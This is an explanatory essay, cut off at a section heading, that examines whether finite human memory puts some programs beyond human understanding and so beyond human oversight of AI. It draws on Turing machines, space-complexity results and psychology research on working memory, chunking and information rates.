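# Finite Memory and Human Understanding: Can People Comprehend Any Program?

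## The argument and the ideas it uses

The tape-length argument is an argument about the limits of human understanding that borrows its reasoning from the theory of computation. A computer with a fixed amount of memory cannot run every program, because some programs need more room than it has. Human memory is finite too. If understanding a program means getting the program, or some account of about the same size, into one's head, then some programs are too big for any head and nobody will ever understand them. A further step concerns artificial intelligence: if people cannot understand a system, they cannot supervise it. In numbered form:

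1. A machine with fixed memory cannot run every program.
2. A person is, for this purpose, a machine with fixed memory.
3. Understanding a program requires holding it, or something about as large, in that memory.
4. So some programs are beyond human understanding.
5. What people cannot understand, they cannot oversee.

Understanding a system here means being able to predict, explain and change what it does without merely running it step by step. Oversight means judging whether an AI system's behaviour is acceptable and being able to correct it.

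The argument depends mainly on two claims about people, that their memory is fixed and that they can understand a program only if it fits in that memory. There is no longest program, so anyone who grants both claims must also grant that people cannot understand some programs. The claim about oversight is a separate premise. It applies to a real AI system only if people cannot understand that system, and the argument up to step 4 establishes only that some such programs exist.

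A version of the argument appeared in a mailing-list exchange in October 2002. Lee Corbin had suggested that most adults are "universally intelligent", or able to understand anything given enough time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied with a sketch of a proof in *Re: Universality of Human Intelligence* (2002). He argued that for any pattern, there is a shortest Turing machine (an idealised computer) that describes it. If even that machine is larger than a human brain, he argued, a person with endless paper could still work through it piece by piece but would never understand the whole. The argument specifies the shortest machine because a program's length alone is little evidence that it is hard to understand. A program of a million identical lines, for example, can be described in one sentence.

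Anders Sandberg, another participant, accepted the proof in a reply also titled *Re: Universality of Human Intelligence* (2002). He wrote that finite beings will always meet incompressible objects that do not fit in their mental hardware, but that understanding is nearly always relative to a level of detail. A rabbit understands carrots well enough to dig them up and eat them, and a biologist understands their chemistry and genetics. How much anyone has to hold in mind therefore depends on what they want to predict. A commenter in the forum thread *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* claimed only that a "single unaided human" will never completely understand something that takes more storage than a brain has. This claim does not rule out partial understanding, or understanding by teams or by people with notebooks.

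The argument is an answer to universalists, who hold that people can understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and external memory, such as paper or computer files. They think people, like any general-purpose computer, already have the full range of abilities this requires. This idea is behind the novelist Greg Egan's comparison of minds to old and new computers. It is also behind the physicist David Deutsch's term "universal explainers", which is the subject of the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*.

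An idea close to universalism also appears in AI research. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain neural networks by finding the causal mechanisms inside them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argued that the field depends on the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise (handle cases outside their training data). They called this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It is compatible with step 4. On their account, a network generalises by exploiting regularities in the world, and anything with regularities has a description shorter than itself. A limit on incompressible programs might therefore not apply to such networks. But a description far shorter than the network can still be too long for a person to understand.

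### A machine that adds one

The argument relies on the exact meanings that "program" and "memory" have in the theory of computation. These meanings go back to *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936), which modelled a person calculating by fixed rules and started from the premise that human memory is "necessarily limited". The resulting device, the Turing machine, has a tape for its memory, which Turing called "the analogue of paper". The tape is divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states, which it uses to keep track of what it is doing.

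A program is a finite list of exact instructions. A Turing machine's program is a table of rules, one for each combination of internal state and scanned symbol that can come up. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, a rule has five parts: the current state, the scanned symbol, the symbol to write in its place, the direction to move and the next state.

The following six rules add one to a number in binary, where each digit is 0 or 1 and the places from the right are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The head starts on the leftmost digit.

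| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | left | halt |
| carry | blank | 1 | left | halt |

In the state "seek", the machine moves to the right-hand end of the number. In the state "carry", it adds 1 as we would add 1 to 1,999 by hand, turning each digit already at its maximum to 0 and carrying the 1 one place to the left. It stops when it reaches "halt". Here it works on 1011, which is binary for eleven (8 + 2 + 1). The scanned square is in bold, and □ stands for a blank.

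| Step | State | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | seek | □ **1** 0 1 1 □ |
| 1 | seek | □ 1 **0** 1 1 □ |
| 2 | seek | □ 1 0 **1** 1 □ |
| 3 | seek | □ 1 0 1 **1** □ |
| 4 | seek | □ 1 0 1 1 **□** |
| 5 | carry | □ 1 0 1 **1** □ |
| 6 | carry | □ 1 0 **1** 0 □ |
| 7 | carry | □ 1 **0** 0 0 □ |
| 8 | halt | □ **1** 1 0 0 □ |

The tape ends with 1100, which is twelve (8 + 4). Each row of the table is a configuration, a complete description of the machine at one moment: its internal state, the position of the head and the contents of the tape. (Turing called this a "complete configuration" and used "configuration" for just the state and the scanned symbol.) Anyone who has one row and the six rules can write out the next row without knowing what came earlier or what the program is for.

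If the machine starts on 111, which is seven in binary, it changes every digit to 0 and carries a 1 past the left end of the number. It then follows the last rule and writes that 1 on a blank square. This leaves 1000, which is eight, so the answer takes one more square than the starting number.

The program, though, stays the same size. A number with a million digits takes a million squares of tape, but the program still has the same six rules, and a person can understand them completely without being able to hold a million digits in mind. The memory a program needs while it runs is different from the memory needed to store it. A computer can lack the memory to run a program that people find trivial, which is a reason for caution about concluding that people cannot understand a program because a machine cannot run it.

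Notation also affects how much space a task takes. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a three-state machine that adds one in unary notation, where a block of n + 1 ones stands for the number n. The machine only has to move to the end of the block, write another 1 and return. But writing the number 1,000 takes 1,001 squares in this notation and ten in binary.

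### One machine for every program

The adding machine does only one job. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which can carry out any program given to it as data, provided it never runs out of memory.

Turing needed a way to write one machine's rules on another machine's tape, so he used a code that turns a whole program into one long number. In this code, D followed by a run of As stands for a state, and D followed by a run of Cs stands for a symbol. Each letter then becomes a digit: A is 1, C is 2, D is 3, and L, for a move to the left, is 4. When the adding machine's states are numbered in order, "carry" is state 2, and Turing numbers the symbols 0 and 1 as 1 and 2. The rule "in carry, on a 1, write 0, move left, stay in carry" therefore becomes DAA DCC DC L DAA, or 311322324311.

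The universal machine's tape has two regions, one for the coded rules of the machine it is imitating and one for a record of that machine's configurations. The universal machine looks up the latest configuration, finds the rule that matches its state and scanned symbol, writes the next configuration at the end of the record, and repeats. Princeton University's *Universality*, a course text, compares this to an interpreter, which is software that runs other programs step by step. Ordinary computers also keep programs and data in one memory, so they can take on new tasks without new hardware.

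A universal machine can imitate any other machine only if it has enough memory. It needs space for the other machine's rules, for its data and for its own bookkeeping, and in Turing's design the record grows with every step. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, attached the same condition to real computers, which can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states only if they have "an adequate storage capacity" and enough speed. If people resemble general-purpose computers, as the universalists suggest, they too have the full range only as long as they have enough memory.

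### Why the tape has no end

The standard theory of computers assumes an endless tape, which no physical computer has, because the theory is about what step-by-step procedures can compute at all. A limit on the tape would mix that question up with facts about particular equipment. If the tape had exactly four squares, for example, the adding machine would fail on 1111, whose successor has five digits, and the failure would have nothing to do with addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes unlimited tape and unlimited time as assumptions that keep a computable function from failing to meet the definition merely because tape or time runs out. Some functions therefore count as computable even though computing them might take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. The assumptions also make negative results very strong, because if no Turing machine can compute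 something, no real computer can either.

Real computers only approximate the ideal of unlimited memory. Turing estimated in 1950 that the machine then running at Manchester could store about 165,000 binary digits, or roughly 20 kilobytes. A hundred sheets of paper, each with 50 lines of 30 decimal digits, would hold about three times as much. Programmers nevertheless write as if memory were unlimited. As Princeton University's text notes, a program that is too large for one machine will run on a machine with more memory. Anyone troubled by the idea of infinite memory can imagine a service contract that supplies more memory on request.

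That contract is closer to what the theory requires than an infinite object would be. In *Infinite vs Arbitrarily Large*, a post to a philosophy of computer science course at Buffalo, Albert Goldfain (2007) distinguished an "infinite" tape, which suggests a machine that begins with infinite memory, from an "arbitrarily large" one, which is finite but to which someone can always add squares. An arbitrarily large tape is enough, because the head moves at most one square per step. After n steps it has visited at most n + 1 squares, so every computation that finishes has used a finite stretch of tape. Even a machine that prints the digits of pi forever has only finitely many symbols on its tape at any moment. Turing described unlimited storage in the same way in 1950, with more and more "being added as required".

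The dispute over the tape-length argument is then about whether human memory is fixed or can grow when a task demands it. Everyone agrees that a brain is finite, but a Turing machine's tape is also finite at every moment. Goldfain thought people were in a very similar position to a laptop with too little memory, since they can train their memories or draw on resources outside their heads. The tape-length argument works only if such additions do not count, or do not count enough, toward understanding. Yudkowsky took that position in the 2002 exchange. In a later message, Yudkowsky conceded that people with infinite time and paper can "stand in for CPUs", but said they may do so without knowing anything about what the result means.

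Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, distinguish between theory and practice in discussing whether people can learn new concepts. They think it unlikely that humans have any expressive power left to gain in theory. In practice, human cognition works under strong resource limits, and learning almost certainly changes what people can express within them. Universalists can cite the claim about theory, while defenders of the tape-length argument can cite the one about practice.

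### What each premise depends on

Supporting the claim that a machine with fixed memory cannot run every program requires an exact account of what such a machine cannot do. Whether a person is a machine of that kind depends partly on how much people can hold in mind at once, which psychology can measure, and partly on what paper and notation add. The premise that understanding a program requires holding it in mind can be tested by asking whether carrying out a program could ever amount to understanding it, and how large an explanation has to be.

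Some programs could also be beyond human understanding because they involve ideas that human minds cannot form, however much memory they have. People already depend on software that no one person fully understands, so whether the last premise, about oversight, holds depends on what they check instead and whether the same checks would work on advanced AI.

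## What a computer with finite memory cannot run

A computer with n bits of total storage for its program, data and internal state has at most 2ⁿ configurations, because each bit is either 0 or 1. Three bits allow 8 configurations and ten bits allow 1,024. This count is enough to prove the first premise of the tape-length argument, that a machine with fixed memory cannot run every program. However, the premise rules out less than it seems to, because a machine that cannot run one program can often get the same results with another.

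### Counting configurations

If the machine receives no outside input, its current configuration determines the next one, so returning to an earlier configuration makes it repeat the same sequence for ever. A machine that has taken 2ⁿ steps without halting has been through 2ⁿ + 1 configurations, including the one it started in. Only 2ⁿ distinct configurations exist, so it must have been in at least one of them twice. Every run therefore either halts within 2ⁿ steps or repeats for ever.

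A timer that must ring exactly 1,000 steps after it starts needs more than eight bits of storage. Eight bits give it only 256 configurations, so it either rings by step 256 or never rings. Ten bits are enough for 1,000 steps, but not for 2,000. Delays can be arbitrarily long, so any fixed amount of memory is too small for some of them, which proves the premise.

For real computers, the limit of 2ⁿ steps is too large to matter in practice. The Manchester machine that Turing described in 1950 had 165,000 bits, so its number of possible configurations has about 50,000 digits. In principle, though, the limit gives a way to find out whether any finite-memory machine will halt, which no procedure can do for all machines with unlimited tape. The method is to run a copy of the machine for up to 2ⁿ steps and see whether it halts. The copy takes n bits and the step counter takes about n more, so this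 method needs roughly twice the machine's own memory.

### The space hierarchy theorem

The timer has one fixed job, but most programs accept inputs of any length, and the memory they need can grow with the input. Computer scientists call this memory "space". According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Juris Hartmanis established in the 1960s the definitions of time and space that the field still uses. In 1965 Hartmanis, Richard Stearns and Philip Lewis proved the space hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems with more memory.

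A problem here is an infinite set of yes-or-no questions of one kind, such as whether a given number is prime. Let r and s be two memory limits that depend on the input's length, with the ratio of r to s shrinking towards zero as inputs get longer. By the theorem, some problem can be solved in memory that is at most a constant times s, but not in memory that is at most a constant times r. For example, some problems can be solved in memory proportional to the square of the input's length but not in memory proportional to the length itself. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Ryan Williams, 2025) uses a version in which both limits are at least the input's length, and a machine must be able to mark off each amount of memory without using more than that amount. Most familiar functions meet the second condition.

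The proof constructs a program, D, that disagrees with every program that keeps to the smaller allowance. D's input is the text of some program M, followed by a run of 1s as padding. D then does the following:

1. It measures the input and marks off s squares of tape.
2. It simulates M on this same input, inside the marked squares, and counts M's steps.
3. If the simulation needs more squares than D has marked, or goes on for more than 2ˢ steps, D answers "no".
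4. If M gives an answer, D gives the opposite one.

D needs only memory of order s. Suppose that some program M solved the same problem in memory of order r. Simulating M takes only a constant factor more memory than running M, and s outgrows r by more than any constant factor, so with enough padding the simulation fits. It also finishes in time, because a halting run cannot have more steps than there are configurations. D therefore reaches its last instruction and gives the opposite answer to M's, so M does not solve the same problem. This is a diagonal proof. If one lists all programs down the side of a table and all inputs along the top, D differs from each program in the column for that program's own text.

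The theorem is stronger than the timer example in that it rules out every method of solving the problem in less memory. But it applies only to infinite sets of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct, and both need almost no memory, though it can be hard to know which one to run.

### Program length and working memory

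As the adding machine showed, a very short program can need a lot of memory while it runs. By contrast, a directory written as a million separate rules, each giving the telephone number for one name, is a very long program that needs little more working memory than it takes to hold a name.

*Taking the Finiteness of Computers into Account*, a research proposal, describes a simple computer that keeps its program and its data in separate memories, each of fixed size. It proposes studying which changes to the data a programmer could bring about on such a computer, and which of them would become impossible if the program memory shrank. Classical computability theory does not answer these questions because it lets both memories grow without limit.

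Yudkowsky's version of the tape-length argument concerns the length of programs, specifically those whose shortest description is larger than a brain. The space hierarchy theorem instead concerns working memory, and D, the program at the centre of its proof, is short enough to explain in four steps. A problem can therefore require any amount of memory and still be solved by a program that is easy to understand. To show that a program is too long for a machine, one has to use the simpler fact that n bits can store at most 2ⁿ different programs, while there are infinitely many programs.

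### Two ways to search a Rubik's Cube

A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, each solvable in 20 moves or fewer. There are 18 possible moves, since each of the six faces can make a quarter turn in either direction or a half turn. Suppose we want a program that finds a solution of at most 20 moves for any scrambled cube.

One program works outwards from the scrambled position and marks each position it reaches to avoid exploring it twice. At one bit per position, the marks alone take 4.3 × 10¹⁹ bits, or about 5.4 exabytes (5.4 million terabytes).

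Another program uses depth-first search. It makes up to 20 moves in a row. If the cube is still unsolved, it takes back the last move and tries the next possibility, and when it has tried all 18, it takes back the move before that. It has to remember only the starting position (66 bits) and the current list of moves (five bits per move). It keeps no record of the positions it has visited, so it reaches many of them repeatedly.

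| Program | Working memory | Moves tried, at worst | Time at a billion moves a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking every position | 5.4 exabytes | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | 25,000 years |
| Depth-first search | under 200 bits | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 400 million years |

A computer with a megabyte of memory cannot run the marking program, but it has far more than enough for the depth-first search, which solves the same problem but takes about 16,000 times as long. People who solve the cube by a beginners' method use neither program. They allow themselves more than 20 moves, so they can solve every position with a handful of memorised move sequences.

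### How far time can replace memory

Williams proved that every computation on a multitape Turing machine, which has several tapes, each with its own head, allows a trade of this kind. In t steps such a machine can use at most about t squares on each tape, so a simulation needs memory of order t at most. In the 1970s John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant reduced this to t/log t, and nobody found a better general method for 50 years. Williams reduced it to √(t log t). For a run of a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, these three limits are a trillion bits, about 25 billion bits and about 6 million bits.

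The method divides the run into blocks of b steps. A head can move at most b squares during a block, so each block affects only a short stretch of each tape. Reconstructing a block requires the machine's state at the end of the previous block and the contents of those stretches as earlier blocks left them. Each of those earlier blocks depends on a few still earlier ones, so the dependencies form a tree with the last block at the root and up to t/b levels below it.

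The straightforward way to compute the root stores a result of about b bits at each of the t/b levels. This takes about t bits in total, so it saves no memory. In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz found a way to use the same b bits at every level. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) explains that their procedure adds each new value into a register already in use instead of writing it in fresh space. Each level then needs only about log b more bits, to keep track of the procedure's place in the tree. The total is of order b + (t/b) log b, which is smallest when b is near √(t log t).

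The simulation is very slow because it recomputes the same blocks repeatedly, and the algebra that lets it share registers takes a number of operations exponential in b. Henzinger and colleagues put the total running time at 2 to a power of order √(t log t). For the trillion-step run, again ignoring constants, the number of steps has nearly two million digits. A halting run in so little memory could hardly last longer, given the configuration count. Computational Complexity (2025), a blog about the field, called the result a "true classic" but noted that the simulation does not preserve the original running time.

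Williams's proof also relies on heads that move one square at a time, so it does not generally cover ordinary computers, which can read any address at their next step. A September 2026 manuscript from OpenAI, which Henzinger and colleagues describe, extended large savings to these computers by showing that t steps fit in memory of order t to the power 4/5, apart from logarithmic factors. In *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, Ben Daniel (2026) proved a much smaller saving for quantum machines and machines that toss coins, by a factor of √(log t), or about six for a trillion steps. In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity* (2026), Williams announced further extensions, which he proved with Danil Sibgatullin.

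None of this conflicts with the space hierarchy theorem, because Williams's limit depends on how long the original program runs. His simulation saves memory only for programs that use a lot of it relative to their running time. A 40-bit timer can run for a trillion steps, and simulating it this way would take 6 million bits instead of 40. Williams combined the two results to prove a new one, that some problems solvable in memory s take close to s² steps or more. If all of them could be solved in far fewer steps, the simulation would solve them all in less memory than s, which would contradict the hierarchy theorem.

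### Whether a small machine can emulate a larger one

A finite machine can emulate some larger finite machines but not others. In a 2020 forum discussion, a commenter called TAG claimed that it can never emulate a larger one, which would mean that a person with less memory than a computer could never work out in their head what the computer would do. An idea from the work of John Myhill and Anil Nerode in the 1950s shows which machines a smaller one cannot emulate.

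Some machines receive inputs while they run and respond to them. Two states of such a machine are distinguishable if some series of further inputs would produce different responses from them. An emulator must have a different configuration for each of two distinguishable states, since otherwise it would respond identically where the machine responds differently. It therefore needs at least as many configurations as the machine has mutually distinguishable states. That many are enough, because the emulator can treat states that no series of inputs could distinguish as a single state.

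A device that stores 64 bits and reads back any one of them on request meets TAG's condition. Any two different contents differ in at least one bit, and asking for that bit reveals the difference. All 2⁶⁴ states are distinguishable, so no machine with 63 bits can emulate it. Another 64-bit device might count the 1s it receives and report only whether the count is odd or even. Its states fall into two groups, so one bit of memory is enough to emulate it perfectly.

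A laptop as a whole is like the first device, because its owner can load software that displays almost any part of its memory. A smaller machine therefore cannot replace it in every use. But a particular program on the laptop may have far fewer distinguishable states than the laptop has configurations, and TAG's claim is no reason to think a smaller machine could not emulate that program.

The requirement is also weaker if the emulator only has to produce the final answer. Williams's simulation can reread its input and recalculate what it has not kept, so it does not need a separate configuration for everything the original machine had stored. An emulator that receives each input only once and must respond immediately cannot reread and recalculate like this.

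### For every memory, some program

The premise is that for every fixed memory, some program needs more. A run that halts uses only a finite stretch of tape, so any machine with room for that stretch and for the program can complete it. Only a run that never halts, such as counting upwards for ever, can outgrow every finite memory. Inferring from the premise that some halting run needs more than every fixed memory is like inferring, from the fact that every whole number has a larger one, that some whole number is larger than all the others.

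The premise thus limits what each machine can run, but it doesn't imply that any single program must fail on every machine. *Taking the Finiteness of Computers into Account* proposes rebuilding computability theory around infinite families of finite devices, which would make this explicit. Each halting run would be too big for the smaller devices in the family but fit on all the rest.

Physics might limit the size of the programs that any computer can run. The course text from Princeton University cites an estimate that, if the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nobody can ever process more than about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. If that is right, no physical machine could run a program that needs 10¹²¹ bits. But this limit would apply to computers as much as to people, so it gives no reason to think that people will fail to understand the programs that computers actually run.

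The tape-length argument works only with a much lower limit on memory, one that applies to all people and that some real or possible computers exceed. Brain size sets such a limit for people working in their heads, but not obviously for people with paper.

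## How much a person can hold in mind

The second premise of the tape-length argument is that a person is, for this purpose, a machine with fixed memory. Turing's 1936 paper, in which he modelled a person calculating, seems to support this. In his model, the person writes on paper divided into squares like a child's arithmetic book.

### Turing's human calculator

In Turing's model of a person calculating by hand, each step depends only on the symbols in view and the person's "state of mind". Turing assumed that the person can take in at most some number B of symbols at a glance. For example, people cannot tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting the nines. He also assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter to a calculation, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them.

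The University of Edinburgh's *Computability and Intractability* (2009), a set of lecture notes, accepts this reasoning for a person doing sums but finds it less clear for physical processes in general. The notes also include the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that anyone can recover only a limited amount of information from a physical system of limited size. A brain is such a system, so the premise is hard to deny if it covers only what is inside the head.

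Turing thought that the limit on the number of states of mind hardly restricts calculation, because a person can write more symbols on paper instead of keeping a complicated state in mind. In a variant of the argument, the person stops after every step, leaves a note on how to continue, goes away and forgets everything. On returning, the person reads the note, carries out one step and writes the next note, so the notes replace the state of mind.

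Most modern texts say that the tape of a Turing machine stands for human memory. Dresner, in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior*, argued that in 1936 Turing meant the internal states. Turing justified the machine's design by the limits of human memory, which would make little sense if the tape were the memory, because the tape is the only part without a limit. On this reading, the tape is only paper, and the machine remembers something when its state depends on what it has scanned. For example, the adding machine goes into the state "carry" only after it has found the end of the number, so being in that state amounts to remembering that it has found the end. By 1948, Turing had changed his usage and was describing the same kind of machine as having an infinite memory in the form of a tape.

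The claim that a person is bounded like a finite Turing machine is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that what a person can hold in mind is limited but their notebook is not. Such a person is a standard Turing machine and, with the right rules, can carry out any program. The claim can also mean that the mind and the notebook together have a fixed size, which would make the person a finite-memory machine. Turing's paper supports only the claim that what a person can hold in mind is limited.

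In a different theory, the brain has something like a Turing machine's tape. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* endorses Gallistel and King's argument that the brain is Turing complete, which requires a memory it can both write to and read from. This would change how the brain uses its storage, but the storage would still have a fixed size.

### Gödel's objection

The logician Kurt Gödel disputed even the claim that a person's states of mind are limited to a fixed, finite number. According to Hodges, in *Turing's philosophical error?*, Gödel praised Turing's work but spent much of his career looking for gaps in the argument. In a 1972 note, he suggested that people might use "mental procedures" to compute some things that no mechanical procedure can, because the mind keeps developing. He argued that as we use abstract terms, we understand them more precisely and come to grasp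 new ones. The number of distinguishable states of mind is finite at every stage, but Gödel thought it might grow towards infinity as the mind develops. His example was set theory, where mathematicians keep formulating stronger axioms about infinite sets. He conceded that nobody yet understood this process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure.

Stephen Kleene, another founder of computability theory, replied in 1987 with a story that Dresner quotes. Someone boasts of being able to calculate a function by rules that are already fixed, but cannot tell anyone the rules because they cover infinitely many states of an "expanding mind". Kleene argued that a method nobody can communicate is not an effective method. Dresner thinks Turing required finiteness for a similar reason: other people can judge whether someone is following a set of rules only if the set is finite. Gödel's critics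 also point out that Turing was analysing calculation by rule and did not claim that all thinking works that way.

These replies defend Turing's definition of computation, but they give less support to the tape-length argument, which is about understanding, and understanding may well involve more than following rules that one could write down. Minsky's remark is more useful here. Gödel himself told the logician Hao Wang that Turing's argument would be valid if there were no mind separate from matter and the brain worked basically like a digital computer. Those two assumptions imply a limit on the number of states a brain of a given size can be in, so a developing mind can only exchange some states for others. That exchange could still make a great difference, because one new concept can replace several old ones, and psychologists have measured how much this helps.

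### Seven items, or four

Most of the measurements are in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, but what those possibilities are varies between experiments.

George Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, brought together two kinds of experiment. In the first, people hear a tone and identify it from a set they have learned. With a handful of tones they are nearly always right, but as the set grows they make so many mistakes that their answers carry no more information than before. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* puts the average ceiling in experiments of this type at around 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six things apart without error. These bits measure how finely people can judge a single thing, not how much they can store.

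In the other kind of experiment, people hear a list once and repeat it. They can repeat about nine binary digits, seven decimal digits or five short words. A binary digit carries one bit, a decimal digit 3.3 bits and a word from a list of 1,000 about ten bits, so the totals are 9, 23 and 50 bits. The number of items varies much less than the number of bits. If immediate memory held a fixed number of bits, anyone who could repeat seven decimal digits would manage only two words rather than five. Miller called the items chunks, and a chunk can be any group of things that a person has learned to treat as one.

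Nelson Cowan (2001), in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, argued that seven is too high, because people in such experiments silently rehearse the list and group its items. He reviewed experiments that make rehearsal and grouping difficult. In one, people play a silent rhyming game while a voice reads out digits they have been told to ignore, and they occasionally have to report the latest digits. In another, they see an array of coloured squares for a fraction of a second and then say whether one has changed colour. Cowan concluded that adults hold about four chunks, with most people between three and five.

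In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) looked for a limit on reasoning rather than storage. They gave academics and graduate students bar charts of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the others. For instance, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, the preference might be stronger for chocolate than for carrot, and that difference might depend on whether the cakes have icing. Such an interaction is hard to split into simpler problems because it involves all the factors at once. Participants were slower and less accurate with four factors than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. The data were in the charts, so the difficulty was not simply in remembering them.

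This is probably the best experimental evidence for the tape-length argument, because it suggests that a small system can be hard to grasp if enough of its parts interact. But a limit of four items cannot be the limit on understanding. If people had to hold each of a program's rules in mind separately, hardly anyone could understand the adding machine, which has six. People understand it by grouping the rules into two operations, going to the right-hand end and carrying the 1.

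### What chess masters remember

William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed chess positions for five seconds at a time to a master, a good club player and a beginner, and asked them to reconstruct each position on an empty board. With about 25 pieces in positions from real games, the master placed around 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. With the same pieces scattered at random, the master lost the advantage. (Fernand Gobet and Simon later pooled a number of such studies and found that masters do keep a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.)

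The master evidently remembered the 16 pieces in groups. Chase and Simon timed the pauses between placements and found that players put pieces down in bursts, and that pieces in the same burst tended to be related, for example by defending each other. The master's groups were larger than the other players'. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated in the same year that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns.

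Training can produce the same effect with strings of digits. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, had a student practise repeating digits for more than 230 hours. His span rose from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and learned to remember groups of digits as race times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. When the experimenters switched to letters, his span fell back to about six.

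So a count of items is a poor measure of how much a person has in mind. The runner who remembered 79 digits and a beginner who remembers seven may both be keeping track of a few chunks, and most of what the runner's chunks contain comes from long-term memory. A programmer who reads twenty lines of code as "sort the list" is doing something similar. Working memory limits how many unfamiliar parts people can relate to one another at once, but this doesn't set a maximum program size, because learning can turn several parts into one. This requires the parts to form recurring patterns, as chess pieces do in real games but not on random boards. Chunking also has a drawback, which Halford had pointed out in earlier work. Someone who treats speed as a single quantity has to separate it into distance and time again to see what happens when the distance doubles and the time halves.

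### Ten bits a second

Chunks take time to learn, so it makes sense to measure how fast people take things in. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, surveyed nearly a century of such measurements and estimated the rate of human behaviour in general at about 10 bits a second. They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. An advanced typist hits ten keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, which makes 10 bits a second. To explain the figure, Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

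Their examples from competitions are easier to check, because the contestants memorise random material:

| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's Cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

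The survey also reports higher rates, with reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, recognising objects at 30 to 50, and speech in 17 languages at 39. "About ten" is therefore best read as an order of magnitude.

Laboratory experiments on simple choices support the same conclusion. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts, William Hick found in 1952 that reaction time grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options, so people gain information at a constant rate however many options there are. Paul Fitts found a roughly constant rate for aimed movements too.

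Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Conscious tasks are most of what matters here, because people don't use those unconscious signals to learn how a program works.

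It is harder to tell whether people store a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister discuss kittens that experimenters raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to a world in which edges covered 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, but that change contains only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information. So a visible change in the brain can reflect little information. This is weak evidence for a general limit, though, because the orientation of stripes is one of the simplest things to learn from a scene.

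Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the figure as a measure of high-level choices but notes that it does not rule out faster thought that never shows up in behaviour. Jiang also points out that a few words can bring to mind a lot of knowledge that speaker and listener already share. As with chess positions, a little new information can recall much that is already known.

Applying information theory to cognition also calls for caution. *Information Theory and Cognition* mentions that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was uneasy about its spread into other fields. The theory is about sets of messages that someone might have sent, while cognition is usually about one particular message. We can therefore compare a program's bits with a typist's bits only after deciding what else the program could have been.

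### What stays in long-term memory

Thomas Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much information people retain. He used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took tests sensitive enough to detect faint memories, such as choosing the picture they had seen from a pair. He measured memory in bits, based on how much better people did on these tests than someone without the memory would. People gained one or two bits a second with most kinds of material. After allowing for forgetting, Landauer estimated that an adult retains around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

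Estimates from anatomy are far larger and much less consistent. Zheng and Meister multiply 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons) by about 5 bits for the strength of each, and get roughly 50 terabytes. They call this a vast overestimate because it assumes that every combination of strengths would make a working brain. *Evolution of the human brain* cites 1.25 terabytes. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* derives 1 to 10 gigabytes from the number of neurons and a particular theory of how they store knowledge. All three are estimates of how much the brain could store, whether or not it ever stores that much.

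These figures leave the brain's capacity uncertain by a factor of tens of thousands, and Yudkowsky's version of the tape-length argument depends on that capacity. Raw capacity may also be the wrong measure, because a person's synapses can reflect only the information that genes supply and experience adds. Zheng and Meister put the genes' contribution at no more than 0.8 gigabytes.

### A lifetime's intake and the size of programs

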